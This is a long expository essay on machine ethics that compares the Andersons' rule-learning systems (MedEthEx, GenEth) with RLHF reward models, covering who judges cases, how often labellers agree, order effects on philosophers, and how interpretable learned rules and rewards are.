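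Even the small reward above, which can be checked by hand, is harder to read than the rule. The rule has a clause for accepting any fully autonomous refusal. In the reward, the same principle holds only because 13 is larger than 12, the most that harm and lost benefit can add up to. If someone wants to take harm more seriously, raises its weight from 2 to 3 and changes nothing else, accepting the antibiotic patient's refusal gets 5 points and trying again gets 8, so the doctor would challenge a decision that he should accept. Changing the harm bound in the rule's cancer clause could not have this effect, because that clause applies only to refusals that are not fully autonomous.

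## Whose judgement counts: ethicists and crowd workers

Both ways of fitting the medical cases took the ethicists' verdicts as given. The verdict on the antibiotic patient alone settled nine of the 18 cases, so it matters who gave these verdicts and how reliable they were.

The Andersons asked ethicists because, as they wrote in 2011, ethicists have "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters", and ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas. Hooker and Kim quote this passage in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) to dispute it. The claim is plausible at least for cases where a patient refuses treatment. Someone who has studied such cases knows to ask whether the patient is in pain, afraid or under pressure from relatives, which a layperson may not think to do.

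But the project drew on very little of this expertise. MedEthEx's four verdicts came from one book by Buchanan and Brock and from the team's own ethicist. The team assumed that the rest of the profession would agree. When the Andersons later put 28 questions to outside ethicists, refused treatment was the domain those ethicists disputed most.

Reversing a single verdict can change the rule that MedEthEx learns. Suppose the ethicist had thought that the doctor should accept the cancer patient's refusal. Working through the MedEthEx search by hand with that one change gives a rule under which the doctor tries again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient would lose a major benefit. Four of the 18 answers change, including the one for the cancer patient. In two of these, the doctor now accepts a refusal that is not fully autonomous and leads to severe harm. By contrast, reversing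 one of the 162,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected would barely change a reward model.

### Objections to relying on intuition

The Andersons' reminder system does not notify the overseer when a patient puts off a medicine that would only make him a little more comfortable. The Andersons based that judgement on Buchanan and Brock's work. Hooker and Kim, who use this case as their example, object that an intuition is not an argument and that morally irrelevant circumstances can change people's intuitions. They add that professionals' intuitions do not differ significantly from anyone else's.

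Hooker and Kim's evidence for that last claim is indirect, as they admit in a footnote. The review they cite covers whether ethicists behave consistently with their ethical beliefs, not how well ethicists judge cases. Hooker and Kim reason that people often act on intuition, so ethicists' behaviour suggests that their intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. This inference is weak because a person can see what is right and still fail to do it.

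Hooker and Kim's other objections do not depend on this evidence. People want self-driving cars largely because human error causes so many accidents, so Hooker and Kim think it is inconsistent to build fallible human intuitions into them. They also point out that the Andersons' method does not help when ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines from deciding such cases, but a machine may have no neutral option. For example, a care robot that does nothing about a missed dose has in effect accepted the patient's refusal to take it.

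Hooker and Kim would derive rules from logic instead. They ask whether the reasons for an action would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails this test, because if everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it.

But the result of the test depends on how one states the reasons. In another of Hooker and Kim's examples, an ambulance driver uses the siren to reach a meeting with his boss on time. If his reason is that he is late for his boss in heavy traffic, the action passes, because few ambulance drivers are ever in that position. If his reason is that being on time is really important, it fails, because the city would crack down on the practice. Hooker and Kim require the most general reason that truly describes his thinking, and they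 identify it by asking whether he would also use the siren to collect his children. This is sensible, but it takes a judgement about the particular case, so their method reduces the need for such judgements without removing it.

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, question an earlier step, the choice of duties. The Andersons preferred Ross's theory partly because it allows for "needed exceptions" to moral rules. Lucas and Comstock reply that this begs the question, presumably because people who hold different theories disagree about which exceptions are needed. They defend a form of utilitarianism under which an act has to produce enough happiness, not the most possible. This theory gives the same verdict as the duties in the Andersons' case of the robot that may override an elderly patient's wishes.

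If two theories give the same verdict, ethicists' agreement with that verdict does not show that either theory is right. MedEthEx started with three duties and could only learn how to weigh them, so its success is not evidence that they were the right three. GenEth partly answers this objection by building its list of duties from the cases, but it still assumes that ethics consists of duties to weigh, which is close to Ross's theory.

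### Experiments on philosophers

Many philosophers answer doubts about intuition with the "expertise defence", the claim that professional training protects them from influences that sway other people. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) noted that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning less affected by factors irrelevant to the truth.

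Most of the experiments use the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Many people think it acceptable to flip a switch that diverts the vehicle onto a side track, where it kills one person, but most think it wrong to push a man into its path. The usual explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect.

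Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups several such cases in different orders. The order affected all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. People who saw the push first tended to judge the switch harshly too, while people who saw the switch first accepted it but still condemned the push.

The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first. When the order of a second pair of cases favoured the same conclusion, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among respondents with a PhD and a specialisation or claimed competence in ethics, they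 were 62% and 29%.

This complicates the Andersons' use of Rawls. They hoped to move from verdicts to a principle, and these philosophers seem to have done that, but both their verdicts and their principle depended on the order of the cases.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested expertise under more favourable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors specialising in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and either the push or a version in which a lever drops the man into the vehicle's path. Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people. The first response would save 200 for certain, and the second has a one-in-four chance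 of saving everyone. Some people read the same options described by how many would die.

| Judgement | Group | One presentation | The other presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave both trolley cases the same rating | Ethics specialists | 26% (switch first) | 56% (switch second) |
| Gave both trolley cases the same rating | Other philosophers | 42% (switch first) | 52% (switch second) |
| Chose the gamble in the first disaster they saw | All philosophers | 79% (deaths) | 32% (lives saved) |
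| Chose the gamble in the first disaster they saw | Non-philosophers | 83% (deaths) | 43% (lives saved) |

The order and wording of the cases swayed philosophers who said they knew the cases, had expertise in them or already held a stable opinion no less than other philosophers. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each question and consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. They spent roughly twice as long as the others on the trolley cases, but order and wording swayed them just as much.

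Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not confirm everything they had found in 2012. The specialists' larger shift in the table could be chance, and this time the order of the cases did not affect endorsement of the doctrine, which 59% of philosophers accepted after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second. They also considered whether the responses to wording might be rational, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. If people read it that way, the wording should have the same effect in the second disaster, but there the answers moved towards the ones people had already given.

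In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) reported results slightly more favourable to ethicists. They tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople, using a preregistered analysis plan. In one scenario, a man can make a noise that diverts a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Half of the participants read that the noise would save the five, and half that it would kill the fisherman. The wording had a statistically significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers. In the disaster scenario, both groups were susceptible to framing. Across all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

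Schwitzgebel asked in the comments whether Horvath and Wiegmann had corrected for running several tests. Wiegmann replied that they had not, and that the shark result would not be significant after a correction, though he expected it to replicate. So the evidence for an advantage is thin, and Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can tell where philosophers have an advantage without an experiment. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found a similar problem with philosophers' verdicts on free will, where experts' answers were related to their personalities.

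These findings may be less worrying for someone building a medical adviser. Trolley cases are deliberately hard and far from ordinary experience, and the participants judged them alone in a minute or two, whereas hospital ethicists can discuss a case at length and ask for more facts. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the standard methods of ethics against these findings, arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers the scenarios. None of these studies tested refusals of treatment, and it is hard to imagine an ethicist changing the verdict on the antibiotic patient because of the case that came before it.

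In less clear cases, GenEth is vulnerable to order effects because an ethicist enters the cases one after another, and an early case can influence the verdict on a later one. Its check for contradictions cannot catch this influence when the two cases have different scores, so the program fits its rule to the later verdict without warning. Asking several ethicists to judge the cases in different orders would show which verdicts are stable, and it would take little work for a few dozen cases.

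### What laypeople accept as moral expertise

Even reliable ethicists might not have much authority with the public. In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) found that laypeople associate moral experts with a virtuous character and concern for others, and consider education and training less important for moral experts than for other experts. Laypeople suggested professional judges as an example of moral experts, but the judges did not claim these qualities for themselves and did not strongly believe that moral expertise exists.

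Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than a well-known ethicist's advice in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. These ratings measure the impression the advice makes, and are weak evidence of whether it is right. The result is not very surprising, because training on people's comparisons rewards a model for making a good impression.

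Advice can also change the judgement of the person reading it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people judged whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. They first read advice, with or without an argument, credited to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The advice influenced their judgements even without an argument. An RLHF labeller who compares two answers to a moral question is in a similar position, because both answers are advice. The labeller's choice may partly reflect which answer was more persuasive.

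*Discerning What Matters* (2025) gave the same 12 moral scenarios to philosophers, laypeople and six language models. The researchers kept only the best human response to each scenario, and used responses from nine of the 12 philosophers they had recruited. This is a fair way to find out how good human answers can be, but it does not measure how a typical ethicist judges.

### How often labellers agree

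RLHF developers have mostly measured agreement, which is easier to measure than correctness. The table adds a figure for ethicists, calculated from the Ethical Turing Test. Two of the test's four outside ethicists, picked at random, would agree about 77% of the time.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% |
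| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who supplied the training data, with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Other labellers, with one another | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowd workers with researchers | About 63% |
| Anderson and Anderson | Outside ethicists with one another | 77% |

The ethicists were about as consistent as the labellers, which doesn't support the idea that experts agree more. But the comparison is rough, since the ethicists answered only 28 questions, all moral dilemmas, while the labellers mostly compared answers to everyday requests.

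If every comparison were equally contested, an agreement rate of 73% would mean that about 84% of people chose the majority answer on each one. In reality, people probably agree almost completely on some pairs and hardly at all on others, and the average does not show which are which.

Training does not make people agree about moral content either. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) studied about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral themes, such as care and loyalty. Agreement was low to moderate on all five. They then trained one model to predict the labels without information about who had given them, and another that also learned each annotator's labelling habits. The first scored 62.6 and the second 72.8 on a 0 to 100 accuracy scale. So part of the disagreement came from consistent differences between annotators, which a majority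 vote would have hidden. However, the annotators were identifying moral themes in tweets, not deciding what anyone should do.

### Answers without settled preferences

People can also disagree with their own earlier judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that many labels do not express a settled preference, tested this on two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored AI answers out of 100, and PluriHarms, in which they scored the harmfulness of requests, also out of 100. They looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 36% were.

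Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave very different scores to exactly the same exchange. One person scored a greeting and the chatbot's polite reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 as showing no real preference, mostly because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. They attributed another 14 to preferences made up on the spot. For example, one annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

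Wording affected harm ratings in PluriHarms. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a more technical request for much the same thing. Among pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The philosophers' choices between disaster programmes also changed with the wording.

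The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistency did not average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority judgement of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Age, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company could not avoid the problem by selecting annotators on those traits.

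However, these results come from scores on a scale, while RLHF mostly uses choices between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two answers can be easier and more direct. Their sample was also small, with only seven pairs of reworded requests, three of which were equivalent. They do not know whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better model. With this dataset it would produce a stricter one, but consistency alone does not show that the stricter annotators were right.

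They also reject carelessness as the full explanation, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Their tests don't detect differences in how labellers interpret a criterion. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their choices will conflict even if each is perfectly consistent.

### Agreement on who benefits but not on what to do

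*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) separates questions that RLHF combines into one. To test whether language models treat people fairly, the researchers had three human annotators judge 100 everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a close friend, also a teacher, bullying students and must either report it or stay silent. The annotators said which option was better for the person described, here the friend, regardless of what was right. They also said which option someone should take, both before and after reading the consequences of each.

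Shafiei and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.92 for which option benefits the person and 0.32 for what to do. After the annotators read the consequences, agreement on what to do rose only slightly, to 0.36.

The agreement rates for each pair of annotators imply that in 94 of the 100 dilemmas, all three agreed on who benefits. All three agreed on what to do in 49 dilemmas before reading the consequences and in 52 afterwards.

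The Andersons' method separates these two judgements into duty scores and verdicts. The high agreement suggests that ordinary people could do some of the scoring, though they might agree less on the finer distinctions that MedEthEx needs, such as whether a benefit is slight or major. If ethicists do have special expertise, it is best used for the verdicts, which the rule also depends on most.

If these three annotators were the judges, the Andersons' policy of not letting machines decide where ethicists disagree would rule out about half of the dilemmas. Ethicists might agree more often, but the outside ethicists in the Ethical Turing Test were unanimous on only 17 of 28 questions. A majority vote would let the program learn from all 100 dilemmas but would hide the disagreements.

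RLHF can learn from all 100 dilemmas too, and its scores can reflect the splits if all three people's choices go into the data. With one labeller per comparison, the choice recorded for a contested dilemma depends on who receives it. Either way, the reward model learns only which answer people chose, not that they agreed about who would benefit and disagreed about whether that should decide the matter.

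### Who sets the standard in RLHF

The agreement rates of the labelling projects also depend on how the companies selected labellers. Stiennon and colleagues selected labellers who agreed with the researchers, and these labellers agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. Anthropic did not select its crowd workers for agreement, and their agreement rate was the lowest in the table. A high rate therefore shows that a company has passed on its own standard, but not whether that standard is good.

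Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of its labellers, of the researchers who wrote the instructions and of the customers whose requests they used, and that these groups did not represent everyone the model might affect. The instructions have the widest influence. For example, OpenAI's decision to put helpfulness first in the training data could affect every comparison in which a helpful answer was also harmful.

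The Andersons' team had similar power over a much smaller system, since it chose the duties, the scales, the cases and the ethicist. But its ethicist decided how to weigh the duties against one another in each case, whereas OpenAI's labellers applied priorities that the company had already set. An ethicist who followed OpenAI's instructions would also have had to choose the more helpful answer. Replacing the crowd workers with ethicists would therefore give ethicists real authority only if they wrote the instructions or were free to depart from them.

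## What can be read in a learned rule and in a learned reward

People will later ask why the machine chose as it did, no matter who judged the cases. Whether anyone can tell them depends mostly on the form of what the machine learned.

### From a decision back to a case

In the Andersons' systems, a person can trace a decision by hand. For the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and risks only mild complications, MedEthEx outputs "accept" because the differentials for accepting satisfy the clause about fully autonomous refusals. The program learned that clause from medical ethicists' verdict on one training case, the man who would probably die without his antibiotic. A doctor who disagrees with the output can therefore object to a specific step. Someone may have scored this patient's autonomy too high, the clause may be too broad, or the ethicists may have misjudged the training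 case.

Anderson and Anderson built this kind of tracing into GenEth. As an ethicist enters cases, the program displays the principle in English, clause by clause, and draws a graph linking each case to its features, its duties and the clause it satisfies. The Andersons proposed that a robot could justify an action by citing the clause that selected it, then offering the cases behind that clause as an analogy.

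The clause that covers a verdict gives the program's reason for it, which may differ from the ethicist's. In the driving example, the ethicist judged that a car should not take over from a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. After four cases, a clause that protected the driver's autonomy covered this verdict. The ethicist then entered a case in which the driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason. GenEth had to tighten the autonomy clause so that it would not excuse this driver, and the tighter clause no longer covered the hospital trip either. In the final principle, only the clause about preventing harm to people covers that trip. The verdict stayed the same, but the program's reason for it changed from the driver's autonomy to the passenger's safety. The later reason is probably the ethicist's, but anyone who consulted the graph after four cases would have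 found the earlier one.

The scores that go into the rule come with no explanation. In one driving case, a driver starts to brake for a hay bale with another car close behind, and the published scores for preventing harm to people are +2 for taking control and -2 for leaving the driver alone. In another, a driver who has not braked is about to hit a pedestrian, and the scores are only +1 and -1. On this scale, a likely rear-end collision matters twice as much as hitting a pedestrian. The ethicist may have had a reason, such as the number of people in the cars, but the program stores only the scores. The difference has no effect here because the harm clause requires only one point, which both cases meet. A rule that had to weigh the two dangers against each other would reproduce the mistake, and nobody could find it by reading the clauses.

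Rules also get longer as duties are added, sometimes very quickly. If each duty favours one of two actions, and the right principle is to take the action that more duties favour, a rule made of lower bounds needs a separate clause for every bare majority of duties. That means three clauses for three duties, ten for five, and 35 for seven, the number of duties in the Andersons' later care robot. A person can still check each clause, but it becomes hard to see what they imply together. Even the five clauses of the driving rule approve both actions in the case of the empty trailer, which is easy to miss when reading them.

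### Scoring every word

A reward model has no clauses to cite. Each comparison also shifts the scores of other answers, so a score can't be traced to a particular comparison in the way that the dying patient's clause can be traced to his case. In 2014 the Andersons said they chose ILP over the support vector machine, a common statistical method, partly because they considered its models almost impossible to explain. They added that people can extract rules from such models afterwards, but that these rules may overlap and leave gaps.

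Researchers have since tried several ways of finding out what a trained reward model favours. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten openly available reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used each model to score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one), about 256,000 answers for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama.

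The raw scores were not comparable between models, with one model's averaging about -30 and another's about 17. The rankings were more informative. A small Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" first, while a Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model mostly to stray pieces of computer code. The researchers saw traces of training for harmlessness in the Gemma model's ranking and for helpfulness in the Llama model's.

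Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from a website where more than 12,000 visitors had compared some 7,500 things, people and concepts in pairs. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked the term about 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, but sampling is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The likely cause is that such words appear mostly in answers that labellers rejected, for example for being abusive, so the models learned to give the words themselves low scores.

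This helps find faults that nobody thought to look for. But it reveals little about how a reward model will score a paragraph of medical advice, because a word's meaning depends on the sentence around it. The researchers also searched for longer answers with high scores and found mostly ungrammatical strings, which a language model would be unlikely to write.

The models' preference for words like "love" and "freedom" had a source outside the comparisons they were trained on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave the ten models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" (success, skills) and "communion" (friends, relationships). On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based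 models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The Llama and Gemma language models already showed the same difference before any preference training. When the researchers trained reward models from both, using identical comparisons and settings, the difference appeared again and persisted.

So a reward contains some preferences that came from the language model the developer started with, rather than from the labellers or the company's instructions. MedEthEx's bias towards rules with few bounds also shaped its result, but anyone can see the effect in the printed clauses.

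Researchers can also look inside the network. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break down the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. There are too many features for people to interpret, so the language model GPT-4o describes each one based on texts that activate it. One feature, for example, responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. A developer who reads these descriptions is relying on GPT-4o's interpretation of the reward model.

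### Finding patterns in the comparisons

The comparisons are text, so researchers can study them without examining a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven collections of comparisons, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. For each pair, they converted both answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent these differences with 32 features, about four of them active for a typical pair, and a language model to describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for answer length.

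On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and using headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In the comparisons that Anthropic collected for its 2022 study, deflecting a question and going along with a violent or illegal request each lowered it by 14 points. Jokes raised the chance of winning on LMArena and on the discussion site Reddit but lowered it in Anthropic's data. Developers often mix such collections, so the resulting reward model is trained on the judgments of labellers who wanted different things.

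Using these features alone, Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices with about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, some labellers had also explained their choices in writing. A feature active in the pair matched the written explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

A pattern in people's choices does not show their reasons. In one collection, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had been irrelevant to the questions. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on this data could learn to mark sustainability down even where a user has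 asked about it.

The method is precise enough to help correct a reward model. The researchers took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and reversed the recorded choices. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of test questions, where guessing would give 25%. After the change, it picked the safe answer in 46.2% and did no worse on other kinds of question.

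### Principles written after the fact

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that comes closest to recovering a rule from comparisons. The method starts with judgements of answers and looks for principles that would produce them, the reverse of using a written constitution to judge answers.

A language model reads pairs of answers and people's choices between them, and proposes principles to explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the program discards those that seldom apply or do not help to predict the choices. The best remaining principles form a short list, or constitution. The researchers test this list by giving it to a language model and counting how many of the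 original choices the model reproduces.

Findeis and colleagues made this test harder by reversing every choice in a set of human comparisons, so that a model relying on its default preferences would do badly. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one, so the principles did carry information about the data. But the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitution. The researchers described a constitution as one of several possible "lossy" summaries of the comparisons.

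Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, investigated how much such a list explains. They point out that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it does not specify what to do when principles conflict. Suppose one answer gives specific examples, the other has bullet points and tidier spacing, and the constitution has a principle favouring each of these three features. A majority vote of the principles favours the tidier answer by two to one. A language model reading the same list may decide that examples matter more.

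To measure this, the researchers used three collections of comparisons and six language models. For each of the 18 combinations, they drew up a constitution of 30 principles and had the language model record which answer each principle favoured, if it applied. Then they turned the principles into decisions in five ways and tested the decisions on held-back comparisons. They also repeated the experiment with an improved procedure, ICAI+, which drops weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples of where they fail.

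| How the principles become a decision | Held-out choices reproduced | Agreement with the language-model judge | Choices reproduced, ICAI+ | Agreement with the judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and judges | 64.5% | – | 65.5% | – |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 73.4% | 64.6% | 78.4% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 71.0% | 62.5% | 75.2% |
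| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 67.3% | 62.3% | 74.8% |

Guessing would reproduce 50% of the choices, so a constitution captures a modest part of what people preferred. A score of 100% would be unrealistic, since labellers in several RLHF projects agreed with one another only about three quarters of the time. Agreement between the language-model judge and the majority vote matters more for readability. Using the same principles, they reached different decisions on more than a quarter of the comparisons. In those cases, the outcome depended on how the principles were combined, which the written list did not specify. ICAI+ reduced the disagreement to about a fifth.

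Clifford and colleagues infer that some of the judge's accuracy under the original procedure came from its own preferences, because a language model can ignore a weak principle or supply a missing one. Many of the principles were weak. Half of DeepSeek v3.1's 30 principles for one of the collections applied to no more than about two of the 520 training comparisons. A principle in favour of "more specific hashtags" can be perfectly accurate on two comparisons and explain nothing about the rest. The extracted principles both overlap and leave gaps, as the Andersons had warned in 2014.

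Language models can also interpret the same principle differently. When two models applied the same principle to the same pair of answers, and both judged it relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. ICAI+ raised this only to 73%. Some of the disagreement is noise, because a single model that applied the same principle twice was consistent only about 80% of the time. The remaining gap suggests that the models interpret words such as "clear" or "professional" somewhat differently.

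Constitutions that predict equally well can also have very different content. On the PRISM dataset, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini each generated a constitution that predicted about 66% of the held-out choices. DeepSeek's list focused on understanding the user's concerns and the context of relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on managing cash flow. A developer who had only one of these lists might mistake it for the labellers' values. The medical cases had the same problem on a small scale, where two rewards fitted every verdict but gave different results for a new choice.

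A rule learned by ILP avoids much of this. Any two readers who apply it to the same duty scores must get the same result, even if the rule approves both actions. Nobody has to interpret "not clearly worse on autonomy" because the bound is a number.

However, that certainty begins only after someone has assigned the scores. A reader of a constitution has to decide which answer is more polite, and a user of MedEthEx has to decide whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous. The Ethical Turing Test compared ethicists' choices of action but not the scores they would have assigned, so it provides no figure comparable to the 72%. The ILP rule's advantage is that it limits interpretation to a few questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. Two doctors who get different outputs can compare their scores and see where they disagreed, whereas two language models that disagree over a constitution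 leave no such record of how they weighed its principles. Building a reward from separately scored criteria from the start, as Gaebler and colleagues did, also keeps the weighing visible.

### The same verdict for different reasons

All these methods have to reconstruct reasons because most comparisons record only a choice. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a verdict without reasons can leave out. Three people and seven language models judged each of 500 short items from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. For three of the five kinds of question, both the people and the models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. One list, based on Ross's prima facie duties, has ten principles, including not harming, truthfulness, keeping promises, justice and gratitude.

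The three strongest models matched the majority of the human judges on 88% to 89% of the items, but their reasons matched the judges' reasons much less closely. In one example, someone asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver answers no, because the car is stolen. All three judges and every model rejected this excuse. Two of the judges gave the reason that the theft is irrelevant to the toll, whereas every model's reason was that the excuse is morally wrong.

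The difference has no effect on this item, but it could on the next. Suppose the driver says no because the car is borrowed. Someone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant will reject this one too, but someone who rejected it because stealing is wrong might accept this one. A reward model that learned only that people rejected the first excuse could generalise either way.

Across all questions about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of the time), while the three strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People also appealed to promise-keeping more often than the models did.

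People also differed from one another, although Machidon and colleagues present the disagreement mainly as one between people and machines. They measured the overlap between two judges' lists of principles as the number of principles on both lists divided by the number on either. For the questions about excuses, the average overlap was 0.27 between two people and 0.24 between a person and a model, so the models were only slightly further from the people than the people were from each other. For everyday questions of right and wrong, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35. The study had only five human judges, all with a broadly Central European background. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its answer.

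People's stated reasons are not fully reliable either, since people often find it hard to describe why they chose something. But even an imperfect reason narrows down what a verdict could mean. MedEthEx recorded more than the choice itself, because the duty scores show what was at stake for each patient, though not which duty decided the matter. For the cancer patient, both harm and lost benefit favoured trying again, and the program built its clause on harm alone. The learned rule and the rival points rule disagree on only one of the 18 cases, and asking the ethicist whether the doctor should still try again if harm were the only thing at stake would have settled it.

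## How many situations each method can handle

The duty scores that make a learned rule readable also limit how many situations it can handle, because someone has to supply them for each one. In GenEth, an ethicist scores every case by hand. EthEl can calculate its own scores from the overseer's five entries, but only because the Andersons had already worked out how a missed dose leads to harm. They called time and probability "meta-features", which affect a score but aren't part of the principle, and left other parts of the system to work out their effect, which moved much of the difficulty to those parts.

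### Filling in the scores

The Andersons' later care robot scores each of its six actions on seven duties, so it needs 42 scores to rank them. If each of the ten perceptions behind those scores is either true or false, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the scores have to be sensible in all of them. That is manageable for one robot in a care home. But a chatbot's users can type anything, so nobody can list in advance what it should perceive.

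People can also disagree about a score. The Andersons hold that the reminder system violates a patient's autonomy when it tells an overseer that he has put off a medicine. Hooker and Kim reply that an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with what that person plans to do. The patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but the message alone doesn't stop him from doing anything. If Hooker and Kim are right, notifying and not notifying should both score 0 on autonomy. The four clauses that MedEthEx learned would then approve both actions when the medicine brings only a slight benefit. With the Andersons' scores, the clauses approve only not notifying.

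Each type of dilemma also needs its own rule. GenEth learned a separate principle for each of its four domains, and the number of cases it needs multiplies as duties are added. After six driving cases, GenEth's scales allowed about 9,100 different sets of differentials, counting each pair of actions once, compared with 18 for MedEthEx. Applied to all the driving sets, the principle's five clauses pick a single action in about 29% and approve both actions in the rest. Many of these sets would never occur on a road, and more cases would tighten the rule, but an ethicist would have to think of those cases and judge them.

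### The manager and the stockholders

In another objection to the scores, Hooker and Kim imagine a company whose manager is unjustly accused of fraud. By testifying falsely against her, the company could send her to prison, satisfy the media and raise its share price. If one stockholder gains a benefit worth 1, a score of -2 for violating the manager's autonomy is enough to forbid the false testimony. If 10,000 stockholders each gain that much, the score would have to be -10,001. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the wrong done to the manager should depend on how many people profit from it.

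This is a good argument against adding up scores. In the hand-fitted reward that matched all 18 medical verdicts, a fully autonomous refusal was worth 13 points, and the considerations against it could total at most 12. If the manager's autonomy were also worth 13 points and each stockholder's gain made a difference of 2, the gains of seven stockholders would total 14 and outweigh it.

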